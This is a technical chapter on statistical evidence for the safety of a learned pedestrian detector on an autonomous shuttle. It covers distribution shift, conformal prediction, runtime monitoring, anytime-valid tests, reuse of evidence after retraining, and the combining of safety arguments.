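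Other common measures of distance are no more reliable than total variation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves that two distributions can be almost identical by KL divergence or by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other, and still differ greatly in their rare extremes. In its example for a million uses, the KL divergence can be below 0.00002 while the worst outcome expected once in a million uses gets at least 5 units worse, on a scale where the average outcome is 1. For the shuttle, if a kind of encounter that the detector always misses rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 10,000, the KL divergence is only about 0.0007, but the misses from those encounters alone are three times the limit. A small distance between old and new images is therefore weak evidence that a claim about rare failures still holds.

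### Starting from a test without failures

The ratio bound requires a known failure probability, but after testing without failures the assessor knows only the number of tests. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what bound on the failure probability those tests support under a different profile. They studied nuclear protection software, which must respond to several classes of plant incident whose frequencies are uncertain.

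Suppose condition i had nᵢ tests and the detector's unknown miss rate there is qᵢ. The chance of a clean test is at most e raised to the power −Σnᵢqᵢ. A 95% confidence bound has to allow for every set of miss rates with at least a 5% chance of a clean test, so the sum Σnᵢqᵢ, the expected number of misses during the test, can be at most ln 20, or about 3. The worst detector spends this whole allowance on a single condition, the one with the largest share of future use pᵢ for each test it received:

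$$\text{pfd} \le \max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

Here α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The shuttle's road test had 29,956 encounters, 1,498 (5%) of them at night. With a night share of 20%, the bound is 0.2/1,498 × 3, or about 4 in 10,000. The assessor would get the same answer by keeping all 1,498 night encounters, discarding day encounters until night made up 20% of the total, and applying the ordinary formula to the 7,490 that remained.

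Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 clean tests in five classes, the rarest of which had only 6. The tests support a limit of 1 in 1,000 if the profile is right. If the rarest class could rise from 0.2% of demands to 10.2%, their formula multiplies the limit by 51, and an exact calculation multiplies it by about 40. A formula that W. Ehrenberger published in 2013 only doubles the limit, which is about twenty times too optimistic.

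An assessor who plans for a shift before testing can cover it with a modest number of extra tests. Adding 300 tests of the rarest class, a tenth of the original total, reduces the worst case to 2.2 in 1,000. Adding 300 tests to every class keeps the original limit valid if one class's share rises by up to 10 percentage points. For the shuttle, covering a night share of up to 20% takes 4,493 extra night encounters. Collecting them on the existing timetable would take 15 months, so the operator would have to run special night drives. Those drives would almost certainly reveal the problem, since a detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 at night has only about a 1% chance of completing them without a miss. If the operator makes no commitment about the timetable, each condition needs its own test of about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

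An operator can also update the calculation as use changes. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) monitors how often each class of demand occurs and recalculates the risk from the tests that class has passed. To estimate each class's contribution to the risk, it divides the class's share of use by two more than the number of tests passed. For the shuttle, the total risk rises from 6.7 to 16 in 100,000 when night use rises to 20%. The operator can then run enough new tests to bring the risk back down, assign a fixed number of tests to the classes where they reduce it most, or combine the two.

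All these calculations assume that the classes are known and that the miss rate within each class stays the same. Both assumptions are reasonable for a reactor, where engineers have a list of possible incidents, but they have no such list for a camera. The calculation has to assume that the system fails every time on a class without any tests.

### Conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, the detector reports a set of outputs for a new image, called a prediction set, that contains the correct output with probability at least 1 − α. The developer first collects n labelled encounters that were not used in training and gives each a score, which is high when the detector had little confidence in the correct output. The threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th lowest score, and the prediction set includes every output for the new image that scores no higher than this threshold.

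The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the n old encounters and the new one is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. This bound holds however poor the network is, but a poor network produces larger sets.

For α = 1 in 10,000, the developer needs at least 9,999 encounters, and with exactly that number the threshold is the score of the person in the sample who was hardest to detect. The shuttle would brake for anything that looked at least as much like a person as that one did, so it could often brake for shadows. The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the developer might have collected. The developer needs 29,956 encounters, the same number as in the road test, to be 95% confident that the threshold from one particular sample is good enough.

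A shift from day to night breaks exchangeability, because the new encounter is more likely than the old ones to happen in the dark. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to address such shifts with weighted conformal prediction in 2019, and Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès did so with adaptive conformal inference in 2021.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
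| Standard | The set contains the correct output with probability at least 1 − α | Old and new encounters are exchangeable |
| Weighted | The same, after a shift in the inputs | The density ratio is known, and the correct output for each image has not changed |
| Adaptive | The long-run share of errors approaches α, whatever the shift | Somebody supplies the correct output after every prediction |

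The weighted version counts each old night encounter four times and each day encounter 0.84 times. The new encounter also gets a weight, and if it exceeds α times the total weight, the set has to include every possible output. The shuttle would therefore need about 40,000 old encounters instead of 9,999 before it could do anything at night except brake.

The ratio may be unknown. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) addresses this problem in electricity grids, where operators check that the loss of any single component would not overload the rest. A fast learned model picks out cases that seem safe enough to skip the full check. When another learned system controls the grid, it can push the grid into a more stressed state, where the same score from the fast model corresponds to a higher true risk. Reweighting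 past data would require knowing the ratio, which the controller has changed. The proposed solution is an audit, in which operators fully check a fresh random sample of current cases and use the results to reset the score threshold for skipping the check. An audit removes the need to justify a ratio, but for the shuttle it would have to be about as long as the original road test.

The adaptive version adjusts its error level after each encounter. It lowers the level when the prediction set was wrong and raises it slightly when the set was right:

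$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here err is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. This works well when an error rate of 10% is acceptable. At the shuttle's level, with a typical step of 0.005, a single error pushes the error level below zero, and the prediction set then includes every possible outcome. The level takes about 9,800 more encounters to become positive again, so the shuttle would brake at every encounter for seven weeks. The proven limit on the gap between the actual and intended error rates would take 27 years to shrink to 1 in 10,000.

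*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) lets a robot decline to act when the predicted risk is too high, with a conformal guarantee of at most 5% safety violations. The median violation rate was 2.7% under the original conditions and stayed below 5% under three kinds of shift, including a change to a different set of tasks. When the noise went outside the range used for calibration, violations exceeded the limit, rising to 5.4% at a noise level of 0.21, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. The paper recommends calibrating on a wider range than the robot is expected to meet, which helps with changes people can foresee and measure.

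Many published guarantees depend on there being no distribution shift without saying so. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems (computer-controlled machines such as cars and robots). They give "no distribution shift" as an example of an assumption that links a proof to the real world, but do not count how many papers make it. The nearest figure is for assumptions about probability distributions, which account for about 92 (4.0%) of the 2,299 elements needed to write the assumptions formally. At most about a fifth of the assumptions therefore mention a distribution. Assumptions about sensing and perception made up 8.5% of the total, compared with 53.8% about models. Any proof that relies on past data depends on the future resembling that data, so these low numbers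 probably reflect what authors leave out.

### Watching the inputs

A runtime monitor checks the shuttle's operation in service and warns or intervenes when an assumption no longer seems to hold. In the day and night example, the simplest monitor counts encounters after dark. The shuttle has about ten a day if their share is 5% and about forty if it is 20%, so the change would be obvious within a day or two, without anyone labeling images. Dong and colleagues propose a general version, in which software keeps re-estimating the operational profile from incoming data and a change-point detector signals when recent data no longer fit the older estimate. The safety case would then change along with the estimate.

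Counting covers only the conditions that someone chose to track. Other monitors are meant to detect unfamiliar images directly. Some measure how confident the network is, others how far the image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation, and others how accurately an autoencoder can reconstruct the image. All of these methods can fail badly. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in the training set.

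A monitor that misses some failures adds its own missed-detection rate to the safety argument. If it catches a share c of the detector's misses, and the shuttle always stops safely when it does, then

$$\Pr(\text{uncaught miss}) = \text{pfd}\times(1-c)$$

With 20% of encounters at night, the shuttle needs c to be at least 52% to get from 21 in 100,000 back to the limit. Developers usually measure the share of unfamiliar images that a monitor flags, which is different from c. A monitor might flag 90% of unfamiliar images and still catch only 30% of misses, because a person in dark clothes can look much like an empty road, which is a very familiar image. The failure probability would then be about 15 in 100,000, still above the limit.

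Measuring c requires real misses. If the monitor caught five out of five, the assessor could be 95% confident that c is above 52%, but the shuttle would need about 24,000 encounters to produce five misses. The assessor might as well test the detector and monitor together for 30,000 encounters. Any estimate of c also depends on the operational profile in which it was measured. Salako and Muhammad assume a stable profile for their safety monitor and restrict their data to one set of conditions, for example dry urban driving by day at 10 to 15 metres per second with one version of the software. The error rate measured for a monitor meant to protect against distribution shift can therefore be valid only when there is no shift.

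False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. The shuttle's camera produces 1.08 million images in a ten-hour day. If the monitor raised a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 of them, the shuttle would stop for no reason 108 times a day.

### Changes that only labels reveal

A monitor of this kind cannot detect a concept shift, because it receives only the images and the detector's outputs. Suppose the town gives pedestrians priority on one street and people go on behaving as before. The distribution of images stays the same, and so does the distribution of outputs from a network with fixed weights. The monitor's chance of raising an alarm is therefore unchanged, so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 1% chance of raising an alarm after the shift. If people waiting at the kerb count as demands on the shuttle under the new rule, and the detector does not flag them, the failure probability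 reaches ten times the limit when they make up just 1 encounter in 1,000.

The laser scanner and later camera frames can show where the man at the kerb was, but not whether he counts under the new rule, so somebody who knows about the rule has to relabel a sample of encounters. About 3,000 new labels, or 15 days of service, would give a 95% chance of finding at least one miss at the new rate. One miss would not be enough to show that the miss rate had risen, since the detector has a 16% chance of producing one in that time even at its old rate of 6 in 100,000. Checking the town's traffic notices would reveal the rule change sooner.

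### Performance by situation

An operator with a supply of labels can track the failure rate directly. *CUBICS*, published in August 2026, divides use into situations, such as rain at night, and estimates the failure rate separately for each. The component can run in shadow mode, where software records its outputs but the vehicle does not act on them. Each correct or incorrect output updates the estimate for its situation. If the system assigns an 80% probability to rain, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in the rain and 0.2 of a miss in the dry. The overall failure rate is the average of the separate estimates, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

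The developers tested the method with the object detector YOLOv12 on a public dataset of American driving images. Recall is the share of pictured people that the detector found.

| Situation | People in the images | People detected | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain at night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

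These figures count every labelled person in each image, including distant and half-hidden ones, so they are not comparable with the shuttle's miss rate per encounter. The drop in fog looks real despite the tiny sample. If recall were 65% there too, the chance of finding 5 or fewer out of 22 would be less than 1 in 10,000, although several of the 22 may come from the same image and so not be independent. Fog is so rare that the drop barely affects the pooled figure. Combining the situations with the method gave the same average recall as pooling, but a measure of uncertainty 21 times as large, because the method also accounted for the shortage of data in some situations and uncertainty about how often each occurs.

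This method is useful for deciding where to test next or when to keep the shuttle in the depot. It is much less useful for showing that the shuttle meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, because each situation would need thousands of encounters and the number of situations multiplies with every factor. Ten two-valued factors give 1,024 situations. The method also assumes a fixed failure rate within each situation and never discounts old data. Suppose the shuttle has 10,000 encounters in the rain without a failure, and then a worn lens coating makes it fail to detect 1 person in 100. After another 1,000 encounters in the rain, the estimated failure rate would be about 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the current rate. The *CUBICS* paper lists both limitations and notes that the method doesn't cover situations nobody has met or imagined.

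In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) test whether a new environment still fits a model that engineers have already verified. They use test data to set a range for each probability of a perception error, and a program called a model checker finds the highest chance of an accident for any values in those ranges. They then use labelled data from the new environment to calculate the probability that its true error rates lie within the ranges. Together, these results support a claim such as 99% confidence that the system is safe on at least 95% of runs.

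Suppose the verified model allows the shuttle's camera to misjudge distance in up to 1% of encounters. If the camera misjudges distance in 3 of 1,000 encounters in the new environment, an assessor who started with a uniform prior can be 99% confident that the model still applies. If it misjudges distance in 8, that confidence falls to about 67%. This graded result is more informative than a test that only detects whether something has changed. Peper and colleagues evaluated the method on two simulated tasks, following waypoints and driving a car up a hill using camera images, both far simpler than driving on a street.

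### Alarms that stay valid at any time

If an operator tests for shift every month and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 95%. Anytime-valid tests avoid this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often the operator checks.

These monitors work like a bet against the safety claim. Suppose the score starts at 1, doubles with each miss, and falls by about 0.01% with each clean encounter. If the true failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, the expected score never rises, because the gains from rare misses at most balance the many small losses. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. An alarm set at a score of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off if the safety claim is true.

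The betting monitor is slow to detect small changes. It would raise the alarm in about four weeks if the detector's failure probability rose to ten times the limit. With 20% of encounters at night, the failure probability is about twice the limit, and the alarm would take roughly a year and 15 misses. Counting night encounters would reveal the cause in two days, so an operator should use the betting monitor for changes that nobody can name in advance.

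*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) builds such a test for robots. A barrier certificate is a function that gives each of the robot's states a danger score, which is never negative and is at least 1 for every unsafe state. If the expected score never rises from one step to the next, a robot that starts with a score of 0.05 has at least a 95% chance of staying safe. A function learned from data can become wrong when the robot's surroundings change. The monitor bets that the danger score will rise, and stakes more when recent steps suggest that it is rising. It needs to know the robot's state but needs no labels. It tests the certificate and does not predict accidents.

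On a simulated system with a valid certificate, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.9% from any of 1,000 starting points, below the 5% limit. Cao and colleagues then tested a robot arm controlled by a learned policy on three tasks, such as opening a drawer, and introduced six faults, including rotated commands and a constant push on the hand. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. With the arm set to stop and lock its joints after an alarm, it left in 19. There were no alarms in the runs without a fault.

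The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed detections. In some runs the arm was outside the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. The robot test also used a lower threshold at the start of each run to catch faults early, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run. With the standard threshold, 40 runs ended outside the workspace instead of 19. A person stepping in front of the shuttle leaves even less time for evidence to build up, so a monitor like this could reveal a lasting change in the streets but could not make up for a miss in a single encounter.

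The robot completed its task in 10 of the faulty runs with the stop and 12 without it. The difference was small because the faults had already ruined most of its work. A false alarm would do more harm in a shuttle, because halting suddenly in traffic can cause a collision behind it.

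## Reusing evidence after a known change

Suppose the shuttle's detector has detected 30,000 people without a miss, and its developer then retrains it on new images. The date of this change is known, unlike that of a gradual shift in the streets, but the previous network made those detections. Moving an unchanged detector to another town raises the same problem, since the failure probability also depends on the operational profile. Large operators face this problem regularly. Waymo had opened its service to the public in ten American cities by early 2026 and planned to launch in London, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*.

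IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use, so after any change the old record no longer counts as evidence. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider this too strict in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. A small change can radically reduce reliability, but they regard that as rare and think the old record should still carry some weight. Other guidelines let developers use the old record, but Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) points out in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* that they don't specify how much weight to give it.

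### Confidence that a change did no harm

Regulators often ask whether a new system is no worse than an existing one. French railway law does so through GALE, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a simplified route to market for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, turned this idea into a belief with its own probability:

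$$\Pr(\text{pfd}_B \le \text{pfd}_A) = \varphi$$

Here A is the situation before the change and B is the situation after it. This φ is unrelated to the earlier φ, which represented doubt about independence.

The belief doesn't limit how bad B could be if the change did harm. As with a single system, a 1% doubt can therefore raise the expected failure probability to about 1 in 100, no matter how good the old detector was.

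Littlewood and colleagues show that reusing the old detector's distribution as the new one's prior is optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new detector is no worse. For example, an assessor might give the old detector a 90% chance of missing 1 person in 100,000 and a 10% chance of missing 1 in 100. A detector that misses 1 in 100 would almost certainly fail a test of 1,000 encounters, so under this prior the expected failure probability after a clean test is about 1 in 100,000. But the new detector might miss 1 in 1,000 where the old one would have missed 1 in 100. This better detector has a 37% chance of passing the same test, which raises the expected failure probability after a clean test to about 5 in 100,000.

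### How old encounters support a new claim

Conservative Bayesian inference can handle the old and new failure probabilities together by searching over joint priors for the two. In their study of autonomous vehicles, Zhao and colleagues assume that the assessor has confidence θ that the old failure probability is at most ε, and confidence φ that the new one is no higher than the old. The prior that gives the least confidence that the new failure probability is at most p puts all its probability on three pairs of old and new values.

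| Old failure probability | New failure probability | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| ε | ε | φ + θ − 1 |
| Just over p | Just over p | 1 − θ |
| Zero, or the lowest value possible | Just over p | 1 − φ |

Multiplying each belief by the chance of a clean record in both situations gives the lowest confidence in the new limit. With a lowest value of zero, this is

$$\frac{(\varphi+\theta-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}}{(\varphi+\theta-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\theta)(1-p)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\varphi)(1-p)^{n_B}}$$

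Old encounters help because they make the second pair less likely. They cannot make the third pair less likely, because its old detector is perfect and would pass any test.

The next table applies the formula to the shuttle, using the same generous 90% belief that the old detector misses at most 1 person in 100,000 and no separate belief about the retrained one. Without any prior belief, the classical test of the new detector would take about 30,000 encounters.

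| Confidence φ that retraining did no harm | New encounters needed after 8,300 old ones | After 30,000 old ones | After 300,000 old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 2,400 | 0 | 16,200 |
| 95% | 9,100 | 5,600 | 34,600 |
| 80% | 21,900 | 22,400 | 52,100 |

If φ is 100%, old and new encounters count equally, but a slightly lower φ greatly increases the new evidence needed. Zhao and colleagues found the same for cars that had driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to support the human-level limit there. To support that limit in a second city, the cars would need no further miles if φ were 100%, about 19 million if it were 99%, and about 170 million if it were 80%.

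In the last column, a longer clean record for the old detector makes the new test longer, which seems backwards. The more encounters the old detector handles without a miss, the more likely it is to have been nearly perfect. The worst prior puts all the doubt about retraining on that case, so a longer clean record also makes it more likely that the new detector is bad. With φ at 95%, ruling out perfection by setting a floor of one in a million only reduces the new test from 34,600 encounters to about 31,200.

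### Improvement whatever the old failure rate

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini remove this effect in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (2022) by requiring a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must have confidence φ that the new system is no worse than the old one, whatever the old system's failure probability was, even if it was extremely low.

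Adding an independent safety monitor can justify this belief, because the new system should then fail only on demands where the old one would have failed too. Better development methods may make new systems safer in general, but they don't justify the belief, because an unusually safe old system could still be safer than its replacement.

Under unconditional improvement, more old evidence never hurts. As the old record grows without limit, the lowest confidence approaches

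$$\frac{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B}}{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B}+(1-\varphi)(1-p)^{n_B}}$$

This is the single-system formula with φ in place of θ, so even an endless clean record only replaces the assessor's confidence in the detector with their confidence in the change. For the shuttle, a φ of 90% would still require 8,300 new encounters, and 80% would require about 17,300. At 95%, φ alone would meet the target, and the assessor could in theory skip the new test. Any mistake in φ would then directly affect the safety claim.

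The formula covers only the limiting case of an unlimited amount of evidence from before the change. In *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) extend the approach to systems that may have no faults, though a learned detector can't benefit from this extension. They find that old evidence helps most while new evidence is scarce.

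### From winter to summer

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a vehicle that has driven in a city through the winter and continues, unchanged, into summer. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the vehicle fails in at most 1 driving scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that the vehicle is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, and wants to claim that it fails in at most 1 summer scenario in 1,000.

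With 200 clean summer scenarios, the published confidence is 0.844 without winter evidence and about 0.899 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. The benefit then levels off. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

Both confidence figures are too high for the stated assumptions. They are supposed to be the lowest that any prior consistent with those assumptions allows, so one consistent prior that gives a lower confidence is enough to refute them. The following prior, from the 2021 theorems, is an example.

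| Belief | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Certain failure | 1 in 10,000 |

The vehicle meets the stricter bound with 80% probability in each season. Summer is no worse than winter in every row except the second, so the probability that summer is no worse is 90%. Bayes' rule then gives a confidence of 0.827 without winter evidence and 0.847 with 1,000 winter scenarios. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit their proof and refer readers to similar ones in earlier papers, so the source of the difference is unclear. They may have assumed unconditional improvement, which would explain why the benefit levels off and would allow a confidence of up to 0.915. But that can't explain the 0.844, because both assumptions give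 0.827 without winter evidence.

The conversion between winter and summer scenarios is also doubtful. By the single-system formula, raising confidence from 0.844 to 0.899 would take about 550 more summer scenarios, not 120. With the prior above, 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence as much as about 160 summer ones. The benefit peaks at 2,200 winter scenarios, which are equivalent to about 260 summer ones, and disappears at about 5,600. Beyond that, including the winter record reduces confidence.

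The study bases its φ of 90% on a fall in the share of adverse scenarios, from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. That fall supports a claim of improvement, but the 90% can't be derived from the two percentages. The inference also requires that the failure rate within each type of scenario stays the same, and that the vehicle fails more often in the types that become rarer. Salako and colleagues state these conditions for stress tests, in which engineers deliberately make difficult demands more common. The second condition might not hold for a learned detector that copes well with rain and badly with low summer sun.

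### What could justify φ after retraining

Retraining is harder to assess than a change of season because it can change the failure rates themselves, raising some and lowering others. Suppose retraining halves the detector's miss rate in daylight and at dusk or in rain, but doubles it for people half hidden at night, from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100. The detector has improved for 99% of encounters, and a test set without half-hidden people would show half as many misses. But the overall miss rate has risen from 7.7 to about 11.4 per 100,000, which is above the limit.

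An assessor could instead base φ on how often retraining has done harm before. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of retrainings are harmless, a developer would need 29 harmless ones in a row. Checking each one would take a large study, since an ordinary comparison would need nearly 900,000 encounters with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 7.7 to 11.4.

For a detector, replaying old recordings can be much better than arguing for φ. The developer can run the retrained network on the 30,000 encounters already on file. If it misses nobody, and the developer used none of those recordings to train it or to choose between versions, the replay is a new test that supports the limit without relying on any belief about the change. The replay should use only images from before the shuttle began to brake, because the old detector's decisions affected what the camera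 saw afterwards.

Developers will want to train on the same recordings, especially those with near misses. *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* warns that reusing test cases biases reliability estimates, because the earlier test results influenced the changes. Even if the recordings stay out of training, testing many versions on them weakens the test. If 20 versions are all just over the limit and miss different people, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Recordings from the old town also can't show what the camera will see in a new town.

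Another option is to keep the old network running beside the new one and brake when either detects a person. The pair misses only people whom both networks miss, so retraining can't add dangerous misses. Such a change justifies unconditional improvement with φ close to 100%, though some doubt remains, for instance about whether running two networks delays braking. The shuttle would also brake for either network's false alarms.

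### Earning wider use in stages

An operator who can't justify φ can limit how many people are exposed to the changed system at first. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale deployment can resolve the uncertainty about a driverless car's safety, but that uncertainty is too great to justify deployment. It proposes combining testing before release with rigorous engineering, feedback from operation and a good safety culture.

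Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how much further operation a safe period can justify. They ask only for a high probability that the next period will also be free of accidents, which is much easier to support than a very low accident rate. The assessor begins with a belief P that the system will never cause an accident. After a safe period, the chance of getting through another period k times as long is at least

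$$\min_{0\le s\le 1}\frac{P+(1-P)\,s^{1+k}}{P+(1-P)\,s}$$

Here s is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first period. A faulty system would probably have had an accident already if s is very low, and will probably survive the next period too if s is very high, so the chance of continued safety is lowest for a value of s in between. With P at 90% and k at 5, that value is about 0.69, and the chance of continued safety is at least 94%.

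| Prior belief that the system never causes an accident | Further operation that two safe months justify, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 days |
| 82% | 2 months |
| 92% | 10 months |
| 95% | No limit |

The last row has no limit because the chance of continued safety never falls below the prior belief. The other periods are for a fleet of constant size, and a growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles operate for 24 months. Those 120 vehicle-months justify another 600 when k is 5, enough for the five vehicles to run for ten more years. If ten new vehicles join every month, the allowance lasts only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps the allowance from falling below about 15 months.

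A car that relies on machine learning can't claim a good chance of never causing an accident, but for a short period, confidence in a very low accident rate has almost the same effect. In Bishop and colleagues' example, there is 80% confidence in at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and the target is 90% confidence in no accidents during the next period of driving. One car drives for a month, three for the next and nine for the third. Those 13 vehicle-months without an accident justify another 39, which nine cars would complete in 4.3 months. The approximation works for about 100 vehicle-months at 10,000 kilometres each, because cars with the maximum accident rate would have about a 1% risk of an accident over that distance.

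*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on the same approach, argues that the approach exposes other road users to undue risk, and that the gradual release of software updates does too. The formula supports this concern about the first stage, because the bound on risk depends only on the prior before there has been any safe operation. An assessor with 80% confidence must therefore accept that the chance of an accident could be as high as 20%. The talk proposes basing each expansion on the safety case instead of accident-free testing. For the shuttle, that would mean keeping a safety driver on board until the detector and scanner had passed their own tests.

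The calculation also assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. After each software release, the developer has to restart the calculation unless they can show that the change did no harm. Bishop and colleagues have not yet combined their method with the theorems about φ. They warn that repairs to a learned system may make its failure probability fluctuate without trending downward. A single accident also reduces the calculated confidence to zero, which is reasonable for a short pilot but not for a large fleet, where even a safe model will eventually have accidents.

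### Planning for changes before they happen

UL 4600 requires developers to update a safety case with feedback from operation, because a case written only before launch soon stops matching the system. Developers track accidents and earlier warning signs, such as near misses. For the shuttle, engineers could record which claims depend on which parts. If they retrained the detector, they could reuse the evidence about the brakes, but would have to recheck the detector's 1 in 10,000 claim and any claim that the detector and scanner rarely fail together.

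The FDA can approve some changes to medical AI before the developer makes them, through a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency published final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the developer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The developer can then release changes that follow the plan without a new application, though changes outside it may need one.

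Such a plan can prevent a developer from choosing the test after seeing the results, but it can't make a weak test stronger. Suppose the shuttle's plan required each retrained detector to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 half-hidden people at night. A detector could show this by missing no one in 299 such encounters, but one that still missed 1 in 200, as before, would fail that test 78% of the time. For a detector with that miss rate to pass about 80% of the time, the plan would have to allow up to 12 misses in about 1,950 encounters. The shuttle has about two such encounters a day, so collecting them on the road would take more than two and a half years for each release.

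## Combining different kinds of evidence

Suppose the shuttle's developer gives the assessor four pieces of evidence: the record of a clean road test, a proof that the network's answer stays the same in small regions around some recorded images, a file showing that the team followed its development procedures, and a letter from an expert who thinks the detector is good. The road test supports an upper limit on the failure probability, but the proof concerns a different property, the file describes how people worked, and the letter gives an opinion. They can't be added together because they don't measure the same thing. Simulated and real tests are easier to combine, since both estimate a failure rate.

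To use all four kinds of evidence, the assessor has to convert each into a degree of confidence in a single claim, then judge how likely the four are to be wrong for the same reason. The second step is usually harder.

### Adding doubts

The road test supports the limit only if the encounters represented real use, the labels were right and the encounters were independent. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident of each. The argument fails if any one of the three is false, and the chance of that is highest when no two of them are ever false together. The doubts then add up to 15%, so confidence that all three hold is at least 85%, whatever the dependence between them:

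$$\Pr(\text{all hold}) \ge 1 - \sum_i \text{doubt}_i$$

If an assessor is 95% confident in each of three subclaims, the confidence that all three are true is at least 85%, or 85.7% if they are independent. To be 95% confident in all three without assuming independence, the assessor needs about 98.3% confidence in each. With twenty subclaims at 95%, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero, and assuming independence raises it only to 36%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) predicts the same difficulty for AI models.

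Dependence matters far more when two separate arguments support the same claim. Suppose each gives 90% confidence that the detector meets its limit. If the arguments fail independently, the chance that both fail is only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If both rest on the same assumption, they both fail whenever it is false, and the chance that both fail can be as high as 10%.

Multiplying the two 10% doubts to get 1% is correct if each argument has a 90% chance of being sound and a sound argument guarantees the claim. If 90% is instead the assessor's confidence in the claim after seeing each piece of evidence alone, 1% is usually too low, because both figures include the same starting belief. For an assessor who started at 50%, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 9, so the two together give odds of 81 to 1, or 1.2% doubt. For an assessor who started at 80%, each piece multiplies the odds by only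 2.25, so the two together leave 4.7% doubt.

### A test and a proof that share a specification

Engineers have long used diverse designs so that one mistake doesn't disable a whole system. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood examined whether diverse arguments can protect a safety claim in a similar way. A British defence standard had suggested pairing an argument based on logical proof with one based on statistical testing. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked out how much this pairing increases confidence in a safety claim.

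The claim is that a program fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. Testers run it on many demands without seeing a failure, and verifiers prove that it matches its specification. The testers' oracle, which judges whether each output is correct, is more likely to be wrong if the specification is wrong. The model pessimistically assumes that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that every program passes verification against a wrong specification. Twelve numbers describe the rest of the assessor's beliefs.

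In a reasonably plausible example from Littlewood and Wright, adding a proof to a test reduced the doubt to a third of what the test alone had left. But they also found that a second argument can lower confidence even when its result is entirely favourable.

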